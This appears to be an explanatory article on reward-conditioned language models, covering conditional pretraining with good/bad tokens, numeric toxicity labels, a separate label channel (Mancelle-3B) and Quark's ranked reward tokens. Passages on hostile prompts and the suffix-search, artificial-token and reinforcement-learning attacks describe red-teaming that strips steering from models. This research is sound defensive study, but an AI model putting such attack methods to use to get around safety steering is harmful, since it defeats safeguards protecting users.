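# Reward-conditioned language models and how precisely they hit a commanded reward level

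## What is a reward-conditioned language model?

A reward-conditioned language model is trained on text labeled with ratings from some scorer. After training, a user puts a label in the input, and the model produces text like the training text that had that label. Most users ask for the top label, but they can ask for any label on the scale. In principle, a user can ask for a response that scores seven out of ten and get one, but the response has to be scored to check that it does.

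### Language models, scorers and the usual training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, which is how *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards, defines it. The model builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of response y to prompt x, written p(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Sampling twice from the same prompt usually gives two different responses.

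Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller set of prompts with example responses, which shifts the model's distribution towards the examples. Somebody has to supply good examples, and the training gives each one equal weight.

A scorer takes a response and returns a number, the reward, which makes it possible to use responses of uneven quality. The scorer may be a classifier that detects toxic language, a rule that checks whether code passes its tests, or a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. The reward is a proxy for what people want, and it can be wrong or incomplete even in fields that look easy to mark. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* points out that rewards for mathematics typically ignore the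 intermediate steps and can misread an answer, and that unit tests are a limited check on a program.

Reinforcement learning uses the scorer to raise the average reward. The model generates responses, the scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that if the objective contains only reward, the best model puts all its probability on the single response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. A perfect scorer would not prevent this collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward.

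The common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another: it is the average, over responses from the new model, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. The training objective becomes

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ original model)

where β, the penalty weight, sets how much reward a given departure must earn. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Fix a prompt, differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each response, and set the result to zero, with a multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. The logarithm of the new probability then equals the logarithm of the old one, plus the reward divided by β, plus a constant. In other words:

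p\*(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The exponential factor multiplies each response's original probability, shifting the distribution towards higher rewards. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

When the scorer is a reward model, the penalty also keeps the trained model's responses in the range where the scorer is reliable. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that such a scorer learned from the original model's responses and is reliable only near them. The same paper suggests that training for efficient reasoning may not need the penalty. Some current recipes omit it, occasionally for practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, reports removing the penalty because two copies of the model did not fit in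 the memory of the two available processors. The exponential formula therefore describes an ideal case of one widespread recipe, not everything called reinforcement learning today.

### Training on labels

Reward conditioning uses the same components in a different order. Developers collect prompts with responses of all qualities and score each response with the scorer. They write each reward into the input next to its prompt, either as a number in plain text or as a control token (a special token that stands for a reward level). Then they train the model by ordinary next-token prediction to produce the response from the prompt and the reward. At generation time, the scorer is no longer needed because the user writes the desired reward into the input.

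None of these steps favours high rewards. A poor response with a low label is a correct example of how to respond when someone asks for a low reward. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) bases a training method for agents on the observation that mediocre behaviour is ideal supervision for matching the reward it obtained, even though it is poor supervision for maximising reward.

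With unlimited data and a network able to fit it, the model would learn the conditional distribution that Bayes' rule gives:

p(y|x,r) ∝ p(y|x) · p(r|x,y)

In this formula, p(y|x) is how often response y follows prompt x in the training data, and p(r|x,y) is the probability that the scorer gives that response the reward r. If the scorer always gives the same response the same reward, p(r|x,y) is either one or zero. Conditioning on r then keeps the responses with reward r, in their original proportions, and discards the rest.

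Both formulas multiply an original probability by a factor that depends on the reward. In KL-penalised reinforcement learning, this factor increases with the reward, while in reward conditioning it selects one reward level, whether that level is high or low.

### A toy example

Suppose a model has three kinds of reply to some prompt. Replies with reward 1 have probability 0.5, replies with reward 2 have probability 0.3, and replies with reward 3 have probability 0.2. A perfect reward-conditioned model commanded to produce a reward of 2 gives only replies with that reward.

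For KL-penalised reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 1, multiplying the three probabilities by e, e² and e³ gives roughly 1.36, 2.22 and 4.02, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Lower weights shift more of the probability to the third kind, whose probability approaches 1 as the weight approaches zero.

| Model | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
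| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Reward-conditioned, commanded 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| KL-penalised, weight 2.18 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 2.00 |
| KL-penalised, weight 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 2.35 |
| KL-penalised, weight 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 2.97 |

In the row for a weight of 2.18, the average reward is exactly 2, which matches the conditioned model, but only 32 per cent of the replies have reward 2. With this reward, changing the penalty weight moves probability from the bottom of the scale to the top, and no weight gives reward 2 a larger share.

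Both methods produce the same distribution of responses within each reward level. Kumar and colleagues split the optimum of a KL-constrained objective into the distribution over reward levels and the distribution of behaviour within a level, and showed that only the first changes. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the same result for language models. Moving probability between two responses with equal reward would increase the divergence without increasing the expected reward, so the optimum keeps their proportions the same. The KL-penalised model is thus a fixed mixture of the distributions that a reward-conditioned model would produce for commands 1, 2 and 3. Reinforcement learning sets the mixture during training, whereas the user of a reward-conditioned model chooses the level.

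### Origins

Labels in the input of a language model go back at least to CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters that Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained on 140 gigabytes of text. They put control codes before the text to mark its source or type, such as Wikipedia, horror stories or product reviews. Some codes were close to rewards. After the code for reviews, a user could add a rating. In the printed examples, the model responded to the top rating, "Rating: 5.0", with a review calling a hair product the best its imagined buyer had used, and to the bottom rating, "Rating: 1.0", with complaints about a flimsy case and a screen protector that did not fit.

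In the same year, two groups working on agents in simulated environments independently arrived at reward commands. One was Kumar's. The other, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), gave its agents commands of the form "obtain this much reward in this many steps" in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. The method is called upside-down because the reward, which an agent normally predicts or maximises, becomes an input. In a small enough environment, the right behaviour can be computed by counting. The agent chooses each action in proportion to how often it came first in the recorded stretches of behaviour that began in the present situation, lasted the stated number of steps and earned the stated reward. Where there are too few records, a neural network replaces the counting.

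Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Their model reads a sequence of situations, actions and "returns-to-go", the reward still to come in the episode. The user sets the first return-to-go. After each action the program subtracts the reward just earned, so the command always equals the reward still to be earned. Language researchers soon took this up. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, likened their labelled pretraining to this approach. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, named it as one of three sources for their method, along with control codes and KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

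Reward commands pose fewer difficulties for a single response to a single prompt than for an agent. An agent's reward depends partly on luck. If it earned a high return by luck, the record of that episode carries a high label, but imitating the record will not reproduce the luck. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged that in an environment with chance events, such records show behaviour that can fulfil a command, without showing the best way to fulfil it. Agents also need to combine the good opening of one episode with the good ending of another, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "stitching" the central limitation of Decision Transformers. A one-turn response largely avoids both difficulties because the model writes every token without outside intervention and the scorer rates the finished text once. Lu and colleagues accordingly treat the response as one decision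 with one reward.

An inconsistent scorer can still introduce luck. Suppose the scorer in the toy example gives the label 2 to 80 per cent of replies of the second kind, but also to 10 per cent of replies of each of the other two kinds. A model that learned the labels perfectly would respond to the command 2 with the second kind only 77 per cent of the time, and with the first kind 16 per cent of the time, because replies of the first kind were so common to begin with. The agent's difficulties also return in conversations with many turns and in tasks that use outside tools.

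### Measuring obedience to a command

The commanded level is the value that the user puts in the input, and the achieved level is the value that the scorer gives to the resulting text. Four measures describe how well the achieved level follows the commanded level.

Ordering is whether a higher command gives a higher average achieved level. Studies of agents mostly report something close to this. Srivastava and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, ran 100 episodes at each commanded return, and found a correlation of about 0.98 between commanded and obtained returns. Some of their agents, though, did not produce very low returns on command. A correlation cannot show that the levels agree, because it would be perfect even if every achieved level were half the commanded one. Chen and colleagues plotted obtained returns against commanded returns and found a high correlation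 on every task, but a nearly exact match only on some.

Calibration error is the gap between the commanded level and the average achieved level. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* for attributes such as anger and formality, at ten settings from 0 to 9. They drew a straight line from the lowest target intensity to the highest, measured how far the average intensity at each setting was from the line, and averaged the ten distances.

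Spread is how much the achieved level varies between responses to the same command. Zhou and colleagues measured it as the standard deviation at each setting, again averaged over the ten settings. A model can have no calibration error but still have a wide spread, as the toy model with a weight of 2.18 would if used to get a 2.

A side effect is a change in an attribute that the command did not mention, such as when a request for more formal text also makes the text longer. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) treat a text as a point in a space with one axis per attribute: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A request is an arrow from the source text to the target. The error of a rewrite splits into a part along the arrow, where the model went too far or not far enough, and a part at right angles to it, which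 is the side effect. Because they compute the first part for each response separately, that part mixes calibration error with spread. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) looks for side effects more widely, in fluency, general abilities and safety, by comparing the steered model with the unsteered one on the same prompts.

Which measures matter depends on the command. A model on a ten-point scale might average 6 when commanded to give a 1, 7.5 when commanded to give a 5, and 9 when commanded to give a 10. Its ordering is perfect, and someone who always commands 10 loses only one point to calibration error. No other command would give them a higher average. People generally use such models this way, commanding the highest reward. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a tutorial, describes setting the reward to its maximum as the normal way to run upside-down reinforcement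 learning. Korbak and colleagues generate after the token for good text, and Lu and colleagues test their model only at the highest reward token.

Someone who asks the same model for a 5 gets a 7.5. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to use the command to get a stated level of reward and no more. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) found Decision Transformers attractive because a user can condition on a chosen level of reward instead of on high reward in general. Good ordering helps such a user only a little. If the achieved averages rise steadily with the command, the user can measure them, make a table, and look up the command that produces an average of 5. In the imagined model no command does, because the averages never fall below 6. Even where the table works, it holds only for prompts like those used to make it, and it does not narrow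 the spread.

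## How are preference labels built into pretraining?

Most of the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, comes from the internet. Some of that text is abusive, some reveals people's addresses, and some is badly written code. A model that learns to predict all of this text will also produce some bad text. Developers can filter out the bad text, but the model has less to learn from, and Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that removing all of it severely damages a model's abilities. Their 2023 paper on pretraining tests an alternative called conditional training, which keeps the bad text and labels it.

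### Conditional training step by step

A program splits each document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. A scorer gives each segment a reward. If the reward reaches a threshold, the program adds a control token meaning "good" before the segment. Otherwise, it adds one meaning "bad". The model then trains on the tagged text by ordinary next-token prediction.

A random 1 per cent of segments get no control token. Korbak and colleagues found that this slightly improved the model's general abilities with almost no loss of reward. They suspect that a model trained only on labelled segments is worse at predicting ordinary text, which has no control tokens.

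To generate text, the user starts the input with the good token. The model has also learned to predict control tokens, so after finishing a sentence it could produce the bad token and continue with a bad sentence. Korbak and colleagues prevent this by setting the probability of the bad token to zero. For code, they let the model generate a good token before each new line and delete these tokens afterwards. For prose, they block both tokens, so a single good token at the start has to steer the whole sample, which can be up to 128 tokens long. Every later sentence has no label, which was true of only 1 per cent of training segments.

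CTRL put its codes in front of longer stretches of text. Korbak and colleagues report that labelling segments worked substantially better, but they give no figures for the comparison and no explanation. The reason is probably that a single document can contain both good and bad text. Suppose a travel page has forty polite sentences and one insult. Labelling the whole page "good" teaches the model that good text contains insults, while labelling it "bad" counts forty harmless sentences as bad. Labelling each sentence avoids both errors. It also puts each label next to the text it describes, whereas a label at the top of a document may be thousands of tokens away from the insult. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also labels segments, and adds that training documents then contain label changes, which give the model examples of changing direction partway through a text.

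The labels are just two tokens, good and bad, so they can't mark any level in between. In the toxicity experiments the threshold was a toxicity probability of 0.00056, so a sentence rated 0.001 got the same bad token as a sentence rated 0.99. For personal information and code style the threshold was zero, so a single detected problem gave a segment the bad token. The detector for personal information also flagged the names of places and organisations, so a sentence that mentioned a city could get the bad token.

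Korbak and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one that gave the best combination of reward and general ability. Moving the threshold changes what "good" means but does not add a third command. Someone who wanted mildly rude text could only ask for "bad" and would get mild and severe toxicity in the same proportions as the training data. Nobody tested the "bad" command, since all the experiments generated text after the good token.

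### The experiments

Korbak and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens. They used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, for prose and 1.5 million Python files from GitHub for code. Each of the three tasks had its own scorer. A classifier estimated the probability that a text was toxic, a detector counted pieces of personal information per character, and a style checker counted breaches of PEP 8, the Python style guide, per character.

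They compared conditional training with ordinary training and four other methods:

- Filtering drops documents with a low average reward and repeats the remaining ones until the model has seen the same number of tokens.
- Unlikelihood training treats good segments normally but lowers the probability of each token in bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's contribution to training by exp(reward/β), where β sets how much the reward matters.
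- Advantage-weighted regression does the same with the difference between the reward and the model's own estimate of it.

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples from each model and averaged their scores, using the same scorer that had labelled the training data. The averages therefore measure only how well the models met that scorer's criteria. As a rough gauge of general ability, they measured each model's KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, or, for code, from the related model Codex. A smaller divergence suggests a more capable model, but the measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was.

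The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training, about thirteen times lower. The conditional score was still falling when training ended. If every sample had been as clean as the segments labelled "good", the average would have been below 0.00056, about half the actual score. This comparison is approximate, because the classifier rated training text sentence by sentence but rated each sample as a whole, and a few very toxic samples can raise an average this low.

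On toxicity, conditional training had both the best score and the smallest divergence of the methods that used rewards. On Python style and personal information, no method beat it on both measures. Filtering scored better than conditional training on Python style, but it had the largest divergence on both tasks. On a benchmark of programming problems, filtering was the only one of these methods to match ordinary training when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but poorly on the other tasks, and the two weighted methods improved the scores only slightly and reduced the models' ability.

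The comparison with filtering is not quite fair because, as Korbak (2024) concedes in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, filtering worked on whole documents while the labels worked on smaller units. Some of the labels' advantage may come from the finer units. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, also found that filtering worked better on smaller units. Dropping toxic documents made toxic output 4.6 per cent less likely, while replacing toxic passages of 2,000 tokens with harmless ones made it 16 per cent less likely.

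Conditional training caused little loss of ability on most language tests. The models did slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 and the personal-information model 72.5, compared with 72.1 for their ordinary counterparts. Conditional training also made samples somewhat less varied.

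### Hostile prompts and late labels

A good token is useful only if it still works when the rest of the input encourages a bad response. Korbak and colleagues tested this by using another language model, InstructGPT, to search for prompts that drew bad responses. They started with a pool of prompts and rated each by the average score of the responses it drew. They then showed InstructGPT four prompts, favouring those that drew the worst responses, and asked it for more like them. They did this for ten rounds.

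On toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained models' average scores stayed up to ten times lower than those of ordinary models, but they kept rising from round to round with no clear sign of levelling off. Conditional training did not always lower the score drawn by the most damaging single prompt. For toxicity, the worst prompt against the ordinary model drew an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the worst prompt against the conditionally trained one. For personal information, the conditionally trained model did worse, with a list of five similar e-mail addresses drawing 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the worst prompt against the ordinary model. It also did worse on Python style, at 0.71 against 0.41, although there the score included the prompt itself. The good token changes what the model usually writes, but a strong enough pattern in the prompt can outweigh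 it.

Developers could also add the labels later, during fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues tested this by taking ordinary models that had completed 50 or 90 per cent of pretraining and giving them labelled text for the rest. The final score on personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with labels for only the last 1.66 billion tokens, and 0.0023 with labels for only the last 300 million or so. The models with late labels were also easier to attack. The fully labelled model took ten rounds of hostile prompts to reach the score that a fine-tuned one reached after one.

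These runs differ in both how much labelled text the model saw and when it saw it, so they do not show that early labels are better than the same number of late ones. The late runs were also handicapped because the two control tokens were new to the model, and its performance dropped for about the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. Korbak and colleagues also tried KL-penalised reinforcement learning, but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how labelled pretraining compares with well-tuned reinforcement learning.

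### Sentences, tags and sources as labels

Prabhumoye and colleagues used larger models, from 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters, and wrote the labels in ordinary text. They cut the training data into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each one from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. One version of their method puts a short statement before the passage, such as "This is a non-toxic post.", and another puts a number there, such as "toxicity: 0.1".

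The numeric label has only two values. Passages rated below 0.1 get "toxicity: 0.1", and passages rated 0.5 or more get "toxicity: 0.5", even if their rating is 0.8. Passages rated in between get no label, and neither does a random share of those at either end. In the version with numbers, about 79 per cent of the training passages had no label. Google also added toxicity tokens to only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data.

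Prabhumoye and colleagues generated 25 short continuations for each of about 100,000 opening phrases and measured the probability that at least one was toxic. Putting the non-toxic label in front of the phrase made this probability 61 per cent lower than for ordinary models when the label was a sentence, and 54 per cent lower when it was a number. Filtering reduced it by 17 per cent. Most of the labelled models' reduction came from including the label in the prompt, which added 54 percentage points for sentences and 43 for numbers, so training on labelled text does little to reduce toxicity when the prompt has no label. At 8.3 billion parameters, the reduction with the sentence label rose to 69.5 per cent.

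*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) inserts a tag into harmful training passages and trains the model to predict where the tag will appear. During generation, a search procedure uses these predictions to choose continuations that make the tag unlikely, and the user never commands a level. The underlying scorer rates text from 0 to 5, but the tag has only one form, so it does not convey the finer rating to the model.

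Maini and colleagues' complete method reduced the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. The method also included filtering, rewriting harmful pages with explanations, and training on refusals, so the figure does not measure the effect of the tag alone. They report that tags introduced only in fine-tuning lose their effect when someone later fine-tunes the model on harmless data, which fits Korbak's finding that labels added late are weaker.

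Labels can also describe where a text came from. MeCo (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) adds this metadata during pretraining. According to Castillo and colleagues, this makes training more efficient and lets users steer the model afterwards, including away from harmful text. A text's source can give some indication of its quality, but it is a category rather than a value on a scale.

### A separate channel for the label

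Castillo and colleagues use the idea of a source label to explain why prompts can override commands. Suppose a model's training text came from Wikipedia and Reddit. To predict the next token without a label, the model has to infer the source from the preceding text:

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, source) · p(source | text)

The sum runs over the two sources. Whoever writes the text controls the second factor, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the prediction towards Reddit. If the source is a separate input, that factor disappears. A control token only partly removes it, because the token shares the input with the rest of the text. Castillo and colleagues therefore give the label its own part of the network.

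Their model, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters, divided between an encoder that reads labels and a decoder that writes text. Every decoder layer can read the encoder's output, but no information flows back to the encoder, so a hostile prompt cannot change the label's representation.

The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into many features, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. Castillo and colleagues started with 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3 model, discarded the unclear ones, grouped those with similar meanings, and selected the groups that best covered the training text. This left 844 units, each with a written description. They then ran the training text through Gemma in segments of about 256 tokens to see which units became active in each.

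For each segment, the encoder receives a list of up to 48 units marked present and up to 48 marked absent, with no information about the others. The units marked present are those whose activity is highest compared with their own usual range. A unit's level of activity therefore affects whether it is listed, but the list does not include that level, so a passage devoted to electrical circuits and one that discusses them only briefly can carry the same mark.

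A model can often predict text from what came before, which gives it little reason to use a label. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut the training documents at 15 per cent of the segment boundaries and shuffled the continuations, so that a recipe might turn into a history lesson. At these points the list of units is the best clue to what comes next. The model also learns to predict the units of the following segment, so it can supply its own labels when the user gives none. This leaves an indirect route from the text to the label, though Castillo and colleagues expect that exploiting it would require access to the model's internals.

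Training used 54 billion tokens, repeated to make about 500 billion. Fine-tuning then used conversations, including 361,000 in which another model had written replies influenced by a random concept.

### How well it steers

To steer Mancelle-3B towards a concept, a user needs a list of units that represent that concept. Castillo and colleagues derive the list either from example texts with and without the concept or from a one-sentence description. They tested 100 concepts with ten unrelated instructions each. A language model scored every reply from 0 to 2 separately for whether the concept was present, whether the reply followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. Without steering, the concept score was about 0.27.

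The main comparison was with Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size that they fine-tuned on the same ordinary conversations. They also trained two more versions of it on the steered conversations. One received the concept as an instruction in the prompt. The other received a list of units with levels from 0 to 10, in the style of SteerLM, a fine-tuning method that labels replies with attribute scores. The last two columns of the table show how much of the concept score remained after two attacks, tested on 50 of the concepts. In the first, a language model searched for a prompt suffix that would remove the concept. In the second, an optimiser adjusted four artificial tokens directly.

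| Model and steering method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Kept after suffix search | Kept after artificial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 | 92% | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 | 88% | 81% |
| Pythia, prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 | 76% | 88% |
| Pythia, prompt, trained on steered replies | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 | 85% | 33% |
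| Pythia, SteerLM-style, trained on steered replies | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 | 26% | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 | 19% | 34% |

Without an attack, the Pythia model trained on steered replies outperformed the separate channel, reaching 1.61 through its prompt alone. Castillo and colleagues object that this comparison favours Pythia because its instructions had the same form in training and in the test. Mancelle-3B scored higher than prompted Qwen and SmolLM3, but the difference could be due to chance, and its replies were less fluent. Those two models had far more training, however. SteerLM-style prompting is best compared with a simpler way of steering Mancelle-3B that picks units by their similarity to the description, because both methods receive the same kind of information. The concept scores were 1.13 for SteerLM-style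 prompting and 1.10 for Mancelle-3B.

Small differences in these scores mean little. When people rated 150 of the replies, they gave the same concept score as the judge 60 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another.

The separate channel does better under attack. Prompting on Qwen and SmolLM3 lost most of its effect to the suffix search. The high percentages for plain prompting on Pythia mean little, because there was hardly any steering to remove. A third attack, which trained a model by reinforcement learning to write harmful suffixes, broke the steering for 2 of 37 concepts on Mancelle-3B, 21 of 47 on the prompt-trained Pythia model, and 11 of 33 on the SteerLM-style one. But an attacker who could write directly into 14 of the decoder's layers reduced Mancelle-3B's concept score from 1.33 to 0.38.

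Pythia differs from Mancelle-3B in its training data and design, so Castillo and colleagues also trained two models of about 400 million parameters on the same data, one with the separate channel and an ordinary one without it. After the attacks on the input, the concept scores were between 1.25 and 1.50 with the channel and at most 0.83 without it. Korbak and colleagues described scoring text as taking little computation compared with pretraining, but labelling enough fresh text to train Mancelle-3B without repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

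### Whether any of these labels grades intensity

None of the main methods teaches the model a scale. The closest attempt is a side experiment by Prabhumoye and colleagues, who replaced the two numbers in their labels with the classifier's ratings to two decimal places, such as 0.01 or 0.67. In their smallest model, this reduced the probability of toxic output by only 7 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the two-valued version. They do not explain the difference. It may arise because dividing the same text among many labels leaves few examples of each, and nothing in the training indicates that 0.01 and 0.02 mean nearly the same thing. They measured how far toxicity fell but not whether a command of 0.3 produced text rated 0.3, and they left degrees of toxicity to future work.

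The SteerLM-style version of Pythia was trained on levels from 0 to 10. In the tests, though, a formula set each level from the similarity between the unit and the concept. Castillo and colleagues did not vary the levels to test whether the replies changed accordingly.

They did vary the steering strength on Mancelle-3B, but this is a setting applied during generation, not a label from pretraining. With units derived from examples, the average concept score rose only from 0.27 at strength 0 to 0.29 at strength 2. It then rose to 0.37 at strength 3, 0.57 at 4, 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6, the highest strength tested. If the score had risen linearly from strength 0 to 6, it would have been 0.79 at strength 3. Someone who wanted an average of 1 could use this curve to choose strength 5. On the judge's scale, a 1 means that the reply mentions the concept and a 2 that it clearly incorporates it. An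 average of 1 could therefore come from replies that all mention the concept, or from a batch in which half clearly incorporate it and half ignore it.

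## How does Quark train on ranked rewards?

Conditional training labels text "good" or "bad" using a fixed threshold. Quark (Quantized Reward Konditioning) uses several ordered tokens to label text the model itself has written. After each round of training, Lu and colleagues have the model write more text, then sort all of it again by reward. Each token therefore stands for a rank in the current collection of responses, and the rewards at that rank change as training proceeds.

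### The training loop

Quark needs a pretrained language model, a set of prompts, a scorer and a number of groups, K. It works as follows:

1. The model responds to each prompt, and the scorer rates the responses. The prompts, responses and rewards go into a pool.
2. A program sorts the whole pool by reward and cuts it into K quantiles, which are groups of equal size. Each quantile has a control token, from token 1 for the lowest rewards to token K for the highest.
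3. The model trains on responses from all the quantiles, with the matching token in front of each prompt.
4. The model responds to the prompts again, this time with token K in front. The new responses and their rewards join the pool, and the old ones stay in it.
5. The process returns to step 2.

The tokens are K new entries in the model's vocabulary. The design doesn't encode that token 3 lies between tokens 2 and 4, so the model has to learn the order from the responses that follow each token.

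Training maximises the average of the following quantity, where x is a prompt and y is a response from quantile k:

log p(y|x, token k) − β · Σ KL(original next-token probabilities ‖ new next-token probabilities given token k)

Each training example comes from one of the K quantiles, chosen uniformly at random. The first term is the ordinary next-token objective, with the reward token as part of the input. It makes the responses in quantile k more probable after token k.

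The second term is a KL penalty, which compares the original and new models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at each position in the response and sums the results. The penalty weight β was 0.05 in the toxicity experiment.

Quark's KL divergence takes the two models in the reverse of the order used in the usual reinforcement learning penalty, which changes what the penalty discourages. Suppose that at some position the original model gives "kind" a probability of 0.9 and "rude" 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Quark's divergence is 0.14, while the usual one is 0.07. If the new model gave "rude" a probability of 0, Quark's divergence would be infinite and the usual one only 0.11. Quark's version therefore strongly discourages the model from ruling out words that the original would sometimes use. Still, with a weight of 0.05, the penalty in the first case is only 0.007,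 whereas raising "kind" from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.095 to the first term whenever the response contains that word.

The reward affects training only through the sorting and does not appear in the formula, so squaring a set of positive rewards would leave the training unchanged. A response can get the same token whether it beats the one ranked just below it by 0.001 or by 0.5.

### Two rounds with ten responses

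Suppose there are ten prompts and five quantiles, and the scorer gives rewards from 0 to 1. The original model's ten responses receive 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. Each quantile gets two responses, and the model trains on all ten.

The model then responds to the ten prompts again, each with token 5 in front. It has only partly learned to follow the token, and the new rewards are 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.72, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.95. The pool now has twenty responses, so each quantile gets four.

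| Token | Rewards in round 1 | Average | Rewards in round 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.75, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90 |

The response with a reward of 0.75 has the top token in round 1 and token 4 in round 2, although its reward has not changed. Someone who wanted an average reward of 0.48 would need token 3 after the first round and token 2 after the second. In the real toxicity experiment, the outputs for every token also became less toxic as training went on.

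The tokens also become less evenly spaced. All the new responses are generated with the top token, so they cluster in the upper part of the scale. After round 2, three of the five tokens cover rewards of 0.60 and above, while one covers everything from 0.10 to 0.35. A user could then choose among several high levels but few low ones.

Quark sorts responses to all prompts together, so a response's rank also depends on the responses to other prompts. If one prompt nearly always draws toxic responses, most of them will get low reward tokens, even the mildest ones. The model then sees few examples of that prompt with the top token.

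### Results against toxicity, sentiment and repetition

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with five reward quantiles on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the responses from 0 for toxic text to 1 for non-toxic text. The model sampled new responses 16 times over 8,000 training steps.

The test compared Quark with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, run with a KL penalty. Each model generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and the highest toxicity score for each prompt was averaged across prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model, GPT-2 XL, predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent writing. Bigram diversity is the number of different two-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

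| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Chance of a toxic continuation among 25 | Perplexity | Bigram diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 |

On creative writing prompts, which Quark had not trained on, its average maximum toxicity was also lower, at 0.193 compared with 0.234 for PPO and 0.572 for GPT-2. On RealToxicityPrompts, the best older method had an average maximum toxicity of 0.314 and a perplexity of 32.41. That method steers GPT-2 with two additional models during generation.

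The lead over PPO is small, and Lu and colleagues did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary between runs. They also used the same scorer in training and testing. Human raters, who compared pairs of continuations for 100 prompts from each collection, found less difference. On RealToxicityPrompts, they judged Quark less toxic in 12 per cent of comparisons and PPO less toxic in another 12 per cent. On the creative writing prompts, they judged Quark less toxic in 15 per cent and PPO less toxic in 8 per cent. They found Quark fluent and on topic more often than PPO in both collections. Quark's clearer advantage is that it reached this level without the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards.

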